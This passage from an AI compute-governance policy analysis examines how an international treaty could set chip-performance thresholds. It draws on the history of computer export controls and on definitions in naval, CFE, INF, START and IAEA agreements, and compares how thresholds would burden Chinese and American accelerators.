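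Performance growth has a larger effect than lifetime. If cards in the middle case lasted ten years instead of five, the year-10 stock would rise from 68 million to 99 million H100-equivalents. If they improved by 30% a year instead of 20%, the stock would rise to 122 million. Old cards add relatively little because newer ones are much faster.

### How much one state could gather

Nobody could use all this hardware together. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of AI chips among the things that verification must rule out, but a violator would face several limits in building one from gaming cards. Take the middle case in year 5, with its 31 million H100-equivalents:

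- **Ownership:** a state that quietly bought 1% of all cards sold over the five years would have 2.2 million cards, or about 310,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Power:** if each card drew 300 watts, including its share of the host computer and cooling, a site of 10 megawatts, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would hold 33,000 cards, or 4,700 H100-equivalents.
- **Links:** splitting a run across eight such sites would cut its value by a factor of 1.5, on Epoch AI's estimate, leaving about 25,000 of their 37,000 H100-equivalents.
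- **Efficiency:** clusters of ordinary computers ran at most about a third as well as the best parallel machines, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, and a similar loss would leave about 8,300.

The last figure comes from scientific computing about 25 years ago, so it is only a rough guide to AI training. Even so, the result is less than 0.03% of the nominal stock, so the nominal stock is a poor measure of danger.

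The remainder is still large enough to break a strict cap. If an H100 runs at half utilisation in FP8, 8,300 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 140 days. Further growth in the exempt stock hardly matters under the lower cap, because a determined state could already gather enough chips to break it. Growth could matter a good deal under the higher cap. If cards improved by 20% a year without using more power, five years later the same eight sites would need 57 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP.

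Gaming cards might not improve in performance per watt with each generation. The RTX 5090 has 27% more TPP than the RTX 4090, but its rated power is 28% higher. A hidden site with a fixed power supply would gain no total TPP from the upgrade.

### Why governments kept raising computer export limits

Governments have already tried to keep a performance threshold useful while ordinary hardware improved. The US Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, but ten years later civilian buyers in China and Russia could get machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS without one (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

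The table lists the main steps and the hardware that influenced officials or exceeded the limit. The last two limits are in a later unit, the weighted teraflop (WT).

| Year announced | Limit | Ordinary hardware of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Many PCs exceeded it by 1997 |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Officials thought they could not control machines below 4,000 to 5,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Manufacturers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 by early 2001 |
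| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | A server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would reach 190,000 |
| 2005 | 0.75 WT | Chinese clusters of ordinary parts ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers |
| 2021 | 70 WT | Servers with 32 processors were approaching the old limit of 29 |

From 1996 onward, the MTOPS figures are the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. The limit also rose in between, to 12,300 in 1999, 20,000 in February 2000 and 85,000 in 2001. Officials wanted to avoid licensing mass-market products that buyers could get elsewhere. In 1997 testimony, the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) concluded that "we cannot control the uncontrollable". It predicted that video game machines might reach 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for military buyers in the same countries, within a year or two.

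Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, or about 73% a year. The bureau's rule of thumb, that chips double in capability every 18 months, implies only 59% a year. The limit rose faster partly because officials based it on whole machines, and ordinary machines were gaining more processors as well as faster ones.

Officials also sometimes raised the limit before the hardware arrived. They had expected 32-processor Itanium machines to be widely available, but IT World Canada reported GAO's finding that only one of ten companies surveyed had one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change. The higher limit nevertheless became international. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States raised its general limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to match the Wassenaar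 Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls.

### What clusters did to the limits

Buyers could also join several uncontrolled computers into a cluster. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did on a supercomputer. GAO expected the manual work to be less of an obstacle in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour.

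*Category 4*, the entry for computers in the US rules from about 2001, covered electronic assemblies specially designed to be combined into a machine above the limit, and some very fast equipment for connecting computers. Neither provision applied to ordinary PCs on an ordinary network.

Reviewers disagreed about what to do. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Two years later, GAO called controls on individual machines ineffective because they could not stop anyone from clustering them. It also faulted the White House for discussing only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers below the new limit. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the think tank CSIS wanted to abolish the performance limits, while the Pentagon's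 Defense Science Board thought software controls would work better.

Governments chose to change the metric. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's decision of December 2005, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put into US rules, a computer's adjusted peak performance is:

APP = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The limit of 0.75 WT therefore allowed 2.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary processors, but 0.83 trillion on vector ones, before a machine needed a licence. The limit did not stop anyone from clustering machines. Officials accepted that China could already build large clusters and concentrated on specialised machines that were harder to replace.

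The new metric also ignored operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had added these operations to handle video and sound, and counting them had overstated scientific performance by up to a factor of two. Ignoring them made sense for weapons simulation but would not for AI. A metric can therefore become outdated even if officials keep adjusting the limit.

The Wassenaar member states kept adjusting the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it from 8 to 12.5 WT. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 WT, which the member states expected to leave room for "a few years' growth". The limit has risen by an average of about 31% a year since 2006.

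A treaty's drafters should expect the same pressure from manufacturers and owners of ordinary computers, but they could yield less to it because the training cap would not rise as hardware improved. Clustering is also a greater problem for AI. GAO's experts thought some military calculations could not be split among linked computers, but AI developers already split training across thousands of chips.

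### Comparing the remedies

The auditors listed 12 ideas for fixing the computer controls, including limits tied to sales figures or to the list of the 500 fastest computers. Four remedies are worth testing for a treaty: lowering the threshold periodically, tying it to the best chips, limiting each owner's total exempt holdings, and tracking bulk sales. The table applies them to the original example of 10 million chips a year. In the rows for periodic lowering, the threshold starts at 4,800 and halves every three years.

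| Remedy | Exempt stock in year 7 (H100-equivalents) | Chips on the register in year 7 | Effect on someone gathering exempt chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed at 4,800) | 6.6 million | 10 million | Has to use older or deliberately limited chips |
| Periodic lowering, new sales only | 2.5 million | 30 million | Has to use chips from the first four years |
| Periodic lowering, including chips already sold | None | 50 million | Has to hide chips that were legal when bought |
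| Threshold that rises with the best chips | 9.7 million | None | Needs fewer chips each year |
| Limit of 16 H100-equivalents per owner | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can hold only 52 new chips per owner |
| Reports of bulk sales | Unchanged | Unchanged | Has to buy 33,000 new chips unnoticed to get 10,000 H100-equivalents |

Periodically lowering the threshold reduces the stock of exempt chips most, but at current shipment levels the register would grow to more than 200 million cards. Applying a lower threshold to chips already sold would also mean finding owners whom nobody recorded at the time of sale.

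**A threshold relative to the frontier** keeps the register small and needs little negotiation once the parties have agreed on the formula. But it rises as chips improve, which is the wrong direction if the training cap is fixed. From the A100 to the B200, the best chips improved by about 64% a year, so a threshold at 30% of the best chip's TPP would have risen from about 1,500 to 10,800 in four years. A US official made a similar objection to the sales-based index, which would have followed the market rather than any assessment of national security.

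**A limit on total holdings** works better over time if the drafters set it in TPP. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 253 chips in the first year of the illustration and 23 in the tenth, so it automatically adjusts to faster hardware. It does not adjust to better algorithms. A state could also evade it by dividing its chips among front companies, and would need 625 companies to hold 10,000 H100-equivalents.

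**Tracking bulk sales** could help to expose those companies without affecting people who buy a single card. But large purchases become harder to spot as chips improve. A buyer seeking 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 158,000 chips in the first year, or 1.6% of all sales, but only 15,000 in the tenth year, or 0.15%. The treaty should therefore also set a reporting threshold in total TPP, and add up repeated purchases by the same buyer. Second-hand dealers would need to report too, since a buyer could otherwise gradually collect cards that gamers had replaced.

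Public pressure will probably push the threshold for consumer hardware upward, so the parties will have to rely mainly on holding limits and bulk-sale reports for that hardware. They can keep the threshold for data-centre chips fixed or lower it, because those chips have far fewer owners.

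## Learning from how arms control treaties define limited equipment

Limits on holdings and reports of bulk sales can keep exempt hardware from accumulating. Arms control negotiators have dealt with that problem for a century, along with states that build right up to a limit. They mostly counted warships, tanks and missiles, which governments own in fairly small numbers, but several of their treaty-drafting techniques would also work for chips.

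### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty (1922) limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan. It defined a capital ship (in practice a battleship or battlecruiser) as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Either criterion was enough, so a navy could not avoid the limits by putting battleship guns on a small hull. This definition applied only to future ships. For existing ships, the negotiators listed by name the 70 that the five navies could keep, and let those ships retain their old tonnage ratings.

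The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships but not of cruisers, the smaller warships that patrolled trade routes. A navy could build any number of cruisers if each stayed within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. That limit was slightly above the size of Britain's largest cruisers, the best that existed, and all five navies soon built cruisers up to it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire but could not afford that many of the new size. Seventy cruisers of 10,000 tons would have weighed a third more than all the capital ships Britain was allowed. Britain spent the next decade trying to get the limit lowered.

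The treaty left a second gap by defining an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. A smaller carrier did not count against a navy's carrier allowance, and Japan began building one, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929. Navies also had to trust each other on tonnage, since they exchanged only dates and dimensions. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit by a thousand tons or more.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, closed both gaps. It redefined a carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". It also limited the cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan, and split cruisers into two classes by whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches in calibre. The United States could have at most 18 cruisers with the larger guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

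Japan then built four cruisers of the *Mogami* class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed in the lighter class. After the treaty ended, Japan replaced these guns with 8-inch ones. The ships had met the definition when they were built, but their hulls could carry larger guns than the definition allowed. A chip would create the same problem if its owner could later unlock extra capacity.

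The London treaty exempted small warships in two bands:

| Standard displacement | Conditions for exemption |
|---|---|
| Up to 600 tons | None |
| Over 600 and up to 2,000 tons | No gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes, and a design speed of at most 20 knots |

The second band is a good model for an exemption, because any ship fast and well armed enough to fight a destroyer would fail at least one of its conditions. France, Italy and Japan all designed torpedo boats to fit the first band, which had no conditions. Japan put so many weapons on its boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

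Some ships fitted none of the classes, so the negotiators listed them by name as "special vessels" and left their tonnage out of the totals. Any other ship built for the same purpose counted in full unless it met the general conditions for exemption, so a navy could not use one named exception to justify exempting a whole class. Japan negotiated an exception to this rule for two replacement minelayers of limited size and speed.

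The parties settled one dispute over wording before the treaty took effect. Navies could replace old ships within each "category", but it was unclear whether the two cruiser classes were separate categories. If they were not, a navy might have replaced old light cruisers with heavy ones. The United States wrote to Japan on 21 May 1930 to say that the classes were separate. Japan agreed three days later, and Britain agreed in June.

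A later London agreement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 1936, loosened some conditions for small and auxiliary vessels. It dropped the limit of four medium guns on small warships and let auxiliary ships carry eight such guns. By then Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Tanks and vehicles that resemble them

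The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990 and the British government published in 1993, limited five categories of equipment. The ceilings applied separately to NATO and to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact:

| Category | Main test | Ceiling for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 |
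| Armoured combat vehicles | Three subtypes, defined by weapon, weight and ability to carry troops | 30,000 |
| Artillery | Calibre of at least 100 mm | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Armed and equipped to attack targets, including versions for other military roles | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | Guided weapons with an integrated aiming system | 2,000 |

A 16-tonne tank was too light to meet the treaty's definition of a tank, but it was still limited. An armoured vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a 75 mm gun counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it fitted no other definition, and each group could have only 1,500 of those. This category therefore covered most of what a designer might build to get under the tank definition. The US chip rules use density bands in a similar way, but the bands don't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600.

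Roles are harder to measure than weights, so the negotiators added lists. The *Protocol on Existing Types* lists the models that each definition covers, such as the American Bradley and the Soviet BMP-2. All versions of a listed model count, even those that can't do the job in the definition, unless the parties have put them on a separate list of look-alikes. For example, every version of the BTR-40, a Soviet troop carrier, counted except the command version, the BTR-40 CP, which was on the look-alike list.

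A look-alike had the same chassis as a troop carrier and resembled it from outside, but had no gun of 20 mm or more and could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count toward the treaty's ceiling, but states still had to declare them, allow inspections, and supply photographs of the interior to show how they differed from troop carriers.

The hardest case was the MT-LB, a Soviet vehicle that could carry troops but that the Soviet army mostly used to tow guns. The Soviet Union wanted it left out. Under the compromise, an MT-LB counted as a troop carrier unless its owner removed the seats along one side and welded ammunition racks to the floor and wall at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that it had already altered all but 1,300 of its 10,200. The compromise replaced a dispute over the vehicle's purpose with a rule that an inspector could check by looking inside.

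The treaty also excluded equipment that was still being manufactured, in museums, used only for research, or awaiting export or disposal. These exclusions had no numerical caps, only a weak check. If a state reported an unusually high number of excluded items, such as 500 tanks in museums, in more than two successive yearly exchanges, the other states could require it to explain why.

The largest gap was geographical. The ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before signing. It also transferred some army units to the navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted. The other states refused to ratify until it gave way in June 1991. The Soviet Union made a statement about the weapons beyond the Urals to the treaty's consultative body, which the *Letter of Transmittal* that sent the treaty to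 the US Senate describes as a political commitment rather than a binding one. Chips could similarly escape a compute treaty's limits in data centres in states outside the treaty.

The CFE Treaty's definitions outlasted the political conditions that produced them. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in December 2007 (UK Ministry of Defence, 2015), but in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) asks whether it could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

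### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It named the existing missiles on each side and gave rules for measuring new ones. The treaty banned every missile of a type if any one of them fell within the limits, and every launcher of a type if any one of them had fired a banned missile.

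The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, so the treaty's definition worked well for the missiles of 1987. But it left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, whatever their range, which later made violations harder to recognise.

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. A state could therefore exempt a missile from the ban by flying it once beyond 5,500 km, then aim it at much closer targets. US senators noticed this in 1988, and the treaty's chief American negotiator confirmed that it was allowed. The State Department later qualified his answer, writing that a missile might still be covered by the ban if the long test used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads.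 The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

This question arose in practice in 2012, when Russia flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 km, just beyond the treaty's upper limit. Its next two tests covered only 2,050 km, and the last may have carried several warheads instead of one. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation, but some analysts saw it as a way around the treaty.

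The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until it ran out of fuel. This is a better measure of capability than a test flight whose length the tester chooses, but it is harder for outsiders to establish. American officials concluded that Russia had tested one missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a clear violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

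Russia maintained that the missile's maximum range was below 480 km. The two sides took the dispute to the treaty's dispute commission in 2016 and 2017 but made no progress, because Russia controlled the evidence. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister, but American officials replied that the missile's range could not be determined from its canister. The treaty ended that August, more than six years after the United States first raised the matter.

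START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had main limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nobody could look inside every missile, so the parties used counting rules that attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type. They also counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, even when it was empty.

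A state might have tried to get a low count by testing a new missile with few warheads. The text in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* sets a floor for many new types:

minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the payload that a missile can carry. If a new missile had a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and its only warhead weighed 100 kg, it would count as carrying four warheads, because 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the warhead's weight is 4.4, which is rounded down. A state could not lower the throw-weight by testing with a light load, because the US Department of State's *Throw-Weight Protocol* required the figure to be at least the calculated maximum that the missile could deliver to a distance of 11,000 km, or 9,500 km if launched from a submarine.

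Under these rules, it mattered whether a missile counted as new. START treated a missile as a new type if it used a different propellant or number of stages, or if it differed from existing types by at least 10% in length or launch weight, or at least 5% in first-stage diameter. A 21% rise in throw-weight also qualified if first-stage length had changed by at least 5%. A state could improve a missile by slightly less than these thresholds and keep its old rating. A joint commission dealt with designs that the formula did not suit, such as a fundamentally new front section.

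A party can also use definitions to protect its own products. START counted a missile as an air-launched cruise missile only if its type had been tested from an aircraft after 1986. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an American commentary on the treaty, the United States wanted to exclude its Tomahawk, a naval missile it had tested from an aircraft before then. A chip treaty that exempted products on sale before a certain date would invite similar bargaining over the date.

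### Nuclear material and capped exemptions

Nuclear material is more like computing power than tanks or missiles are, because small amounts add up to a weapon. The IAEA plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

States can ask the agency to exempt small amounts from inspection. The agency's standard agreement caps the total for the whole country, so 100 laboratories cannot each claim their own allowance:

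| Material | Significant quantity | Most that a state can exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg, shared with enriched uranium |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same 1 kg, counting weight × enrichment |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Same 1 kg, counting weight × 5 × enrichment² |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

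Enrichment is the fraction of uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state that exempts no other enriched material can exempt 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, because 125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1. This uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifteenth of a significant quantity.

The two enrichment formulas give the same answer at 20%, so a state gains nothing by stopping at 19.9%. Under American chip rules, by contrast, a data-centre chip with a density of 3 is not covered at all if its TPP is 2,399, but is covered if its TPP is 2,400.

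Exempt material stays on record because the state has to apply for the exemption. Inspections apply again if an operator wants to process or store it together with inspected material. The scheme also limits the total amount of exempt material.

This approach still depends on the significant quantity being right. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kg. The agency has kept the number anyway. A similar figure for computing would become outdated much faster as algorithms improved.

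### Devices that carry over to chips

| Device | Version for chips | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Named lists beside numerical tests | List existing chips by name and use TPP and memory bandwidth for new ones | Well |
| Type rule | Count every product made from a listed die unless the parties exempt it by name | Well, though it catches some gaming cards |
| Rating floor | Rate a new chip at no less than a set share of what its silicon could do | Well for accelerators, badly for ordinary processors |
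| Look-alike list | Keep weakened versions on the register, outside the limits | Only if the weakening is permanent |
| Presumed contents | Count every accelerator slot in a declared server as full | Well |
| Conditions on small classes | Exempt slow chips only if they also have slow links and little memory | Well |
| National cap on exemptions | Cap the total TPP of exempt accelerators in each country | Well under a high training cap, badly under a strict one |

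A CFE-style type rule that grouped chips by die design would have counted the H20, a version of the H100, as an H100 until the other parties agreed to list it separately. A 40% rating floor would also have covered the H20. Its die is the size of the H100's, so its rating could not have fallen below 40% of the H100's TPP. That is about 6,330, well above the main US threshold of 4,800.

Both rules would also cover chips that nobody is worried about. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, shares its die design with the L40S, so the parties would have to register it or exempt it by name. Manufacturers also sell partly defective dies as slower products, and it would be unfair to rate these as if they were fully working. The MT-LB compromise suggests accepting a lower rating only if the change is physical, as with CPUs that have matrix circuits, and inspectors would need to confirm the change in a laboratory.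 A floor based on silicon area makes no sense for ordinary processors, which use most of their area for other things.

A national cap on exemptions would stop owners from using front companies to get around a per-owner limit. To set the cap, drafters would need to define a "significant quantity" of computing, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Suppose they define it as the number of H100s that could reach the treaty's training cap in a year, running in FP8 at half utilisation. That is 32 H100s for a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 3,200 for 10²⁶. If a country could exempt an eighth of that quantity, the ratio the IAEA uses for plutonium, the national caps would be four H100s and about 400.

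Four H100s would not be enough for one university department, so the strict cap would leave almost no exemption to administer. A total of 400 would be useful for a small country but would meet little of the demand in the United States or China. Giving larger countries more would defeat the purpose, since the danger depends on the amount held, not on the size of the country.

### Where the comparison breaks down

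Weapons change slowly enough that treaties can go years between reviews. Capital ships normally served 20 years under the Washington treaty, which scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years. At the recent rate of improvement, the best chips would become some 50 times faster in that time. The CFE treaty's approach suits chips better. States had to report new types of equipment when they entered service, and the parties had to begin updating the treaty's lists within 60 days, without ratifying the treaty again. But the CFE ceilings stayed the same, and a chip treaty could likewise update its product list this easily and still have the wrong threshold.

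The number and ownership of chips pose a bigger difficulty. The CFE ceilings together allowed 157,600 weapons, nearly all held by armies, whereas private companies and individuals own most of the world's millions of accelerators and gaming cards. The older treaties have few provisions on civilian goods, but the Washington treaty did forbid navies from preparing merchant ships for weapons in peacetime, beyond strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. This restricted the conversion of civilian ships to military use without restricting civilian shipping itself. The nearest equivalent for gaming cards would be to leave individual owners alone and restrict the large installations and fast links that make the cards useful for training.

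Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them. That makes the chips comparable to missiles as long as the treaty concerns accelerators, but the comparison is much weaker for a cap so strict that a few dozen chips can break it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that customs records would miss a cheater who used older chips or made chips domestically.

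Inspectors can recognise many weapons by their shape, and START made use of this. The US Department of State's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* lists size criteria based on real missiles, such as 8.2 by 2.2 metres for the American Peacekeeper. Chips are too small for such a rule to work. START also required some items to be "distinguishable", meaning that they had functional differences visible by satellite or, failing that, during an inspection. Chips that look identical can differ tenfold in speed, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and electrical tests.

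The most serious difference between chips and the equipment limited by arms control treaties is that chips can be combined over a network. Two tanks cannot be combined into one tank of twice the size, and other countries can see a navy assembling a fleet. Under New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the first stage of a missile stored in pieces counted as a whole missile, because the other stages were useless without it. Computing has no equivalent part, since several slower chips can replace almost any chip. Nuclear material can also be combined, but someone has to bring it together physically, whereas chips in different buildings need only a connection. A rule that ends an exemption when exempt and covered hardware are mixed would therefore have to apply to hardware connected by a network as well as hardware in the same building.

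A chip's performance is easier to verify than a missile's range. The United States and Russia argued for years about how far Russia's 9M729 missile could fly, and they could not settle the question without a test flight that both trusted. Either side can measure a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed in a laboratory in an afternoon, and can repeat the test on another sample.

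## Negotiating one threshold among states with unequal chip industries

Any government with a laboratory can check a chip's rating, but governments that agree on the ratings may still want very different thresholds. How much a threshold burdens a country depends on the chips it makes and owns. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

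### Rating Chinese and American accelerators

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. Its two logic dies are about 400 mm² each, which gives a density of 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10. The older Ascend 910C has a higher TPP, which McGuire puts at 80% of the H200's, or about 12,700, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The 910C's two dies cover about 1,330 mm².

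| Chip | Designer | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon (China) | About 4,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei (China) | 8,000 | About 800 | About 10 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei (China) | About 12,700 | About 1,330 | About 9.5 |
| H200 | Nvidia (US) | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B200 | Nvidia (US) | 36,000 | At most 1,716 | At least 21 |
| B300 | Nvidia (US) | 54,000 | At most 1,716 | At least 31 |

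The Siyuan's rating is based on McGuire's estimate that it has 80% of the A100's performance, and the B300's on its 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 seems to have separate dies for input and output. If Huawei makes these dies with non-planar transistors, they count towards the chip's area, and its density is lower than 10.

Huawei's newer 950 chip is slower than its older 910C because of where the dies are made. Many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei expects to rely much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature process, so Huawei probably chose smaller ones to get more working chips.

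### How each metric shifts the burden

A performance density test, which divides a chip's TPP by its area, favours chips made on older processes. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits 224 million. Suppose a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 needs 500 mm² on the TSMC process. Its performance density is 8, which puts it in the strict US category. The same circuits at the same clock speed would take about 990 mm² on SMIC's process, so the performance density would be about 4 and the chip would fall into the lighter category. A treaty with these tests would put heavier obligations on the Taiwanese-made chip for the same computing power.

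Under the US rules, this bias affects only chips with a TPP below 4,800. A treaty that used density alone, with a threshold of 12, would cover all three Nvidia chips in the table and neither Ascend chip.

A per-chip TPP threshold favours whoever builds large systems from weaker chips, which is Huawei's strategy. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950s for a total TPP of about 65.5 million, compared with 3.9 million for Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. If the treaty set its threshold at 15,000 TPP per chip, the Nvidia rack's owner would have to register all 72 chips, while the SuperPoD's owner would register none, despite having 17 times the computing power. At half utilisation in FP8, the SuperPoD would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

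Lowering the threshold to 4,800 removes that exemption and gives China more of the paperwork. The average Huawei accelerator made in 2026 has the computing power of about 0.6 H100s, compared with 3.9 for the average Nvidia accelerator, so Chinese owners would have to register between six and seven times as many chips for the same computing power. The Siyuan 590 would still fall below a threshold based on TPP alone. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 accelerators in 2026, which would equal about 76,000 H100s if all were Siyuans.

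A limit on total TPP treats the two designs alike. MIRI's cluster threshold of 253,440 allows an unmonitored group of 31 Ascend 950s, 20 Ascend 910Cs or four B300s. But these groups differ in memory bandwidth. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory reads 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so 31 of them have a combined bandwidth of 124 TB/s, compared with 32 TB/s for four B300s. The Ascend 950 group would therefore be much better at generating text, which is much of the work in reinforcement learning.

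MIRI's alternative limit of 1,280 GB of memory would reverse this. It would allow only eight of those Ascends, at 144 GB each, but still allow four B300s, at 288 GB each. The two groups would then have the same bandwidth, but the B300 group would have more than three times the TPP, so both delegations would probably treat a memory test as more than a technical detail.

China could also object that TPP overstates the performance of its chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, although it has 80% of the TPP. Part of the reason is Huawei's less mature software, which can improve after a treaty takes effect, so it would be unwise to permanently count Chinese chips at less than their TPP. But at the time of signing, China would get about three-quarters as much useful work as the United States from the same total TPP.

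These interests will also change. Huawei plans a sevenfold performance gain over two chip generations, partly through faster arithmetic in short number formats, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). That would raise the TPP of its best chip from 8,000 to about 56,000. A threshold of 15,000 would exempt Huawei's chips at first but cover them within a few years.

### States that make parts or only buy chips

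Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands own few of the world's accelerators but supply most of what goes into them. A threshold would affect them mainly by determining which production they had to report. Lowering it would bring more of TSMC's customers under the treaty, and a density test would most affect the advanced processes that TSMC sells at the highest prices.

South Korea has more at stake in a memory test. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Before the United States restricted memory sales to China in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators would miss a stockpile like this, so South Korea would probably have to report memory sales too.

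The Dutch company ASML would care about the rest of the treaty, even though no chip threshold mentions the lithography machines it makes. Export controls on advanced machines are a main reason SMIC is behind TSMC. If China joined and accepted monitoring of its factories, the Dutch could argue that those controls had lost their purpose. Washington would probably want to keep them in case the treaty collapsed.

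States that only buy chips have less to hide, because every accelerator they own has crossed a border and left records with the seller. They are more worried about supply. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This leaves most buyers dependent on American designs. The US rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can avoid a licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. Governments in this position will want a treaty to guarantee access to chips below the threshold and to declared chips above it.

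### What Washington and Beijing have done

US policy has changed repeatedly since early 2025. The government stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them, approved the faster H200, and in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. None of these rules limits what an American company may train at home.

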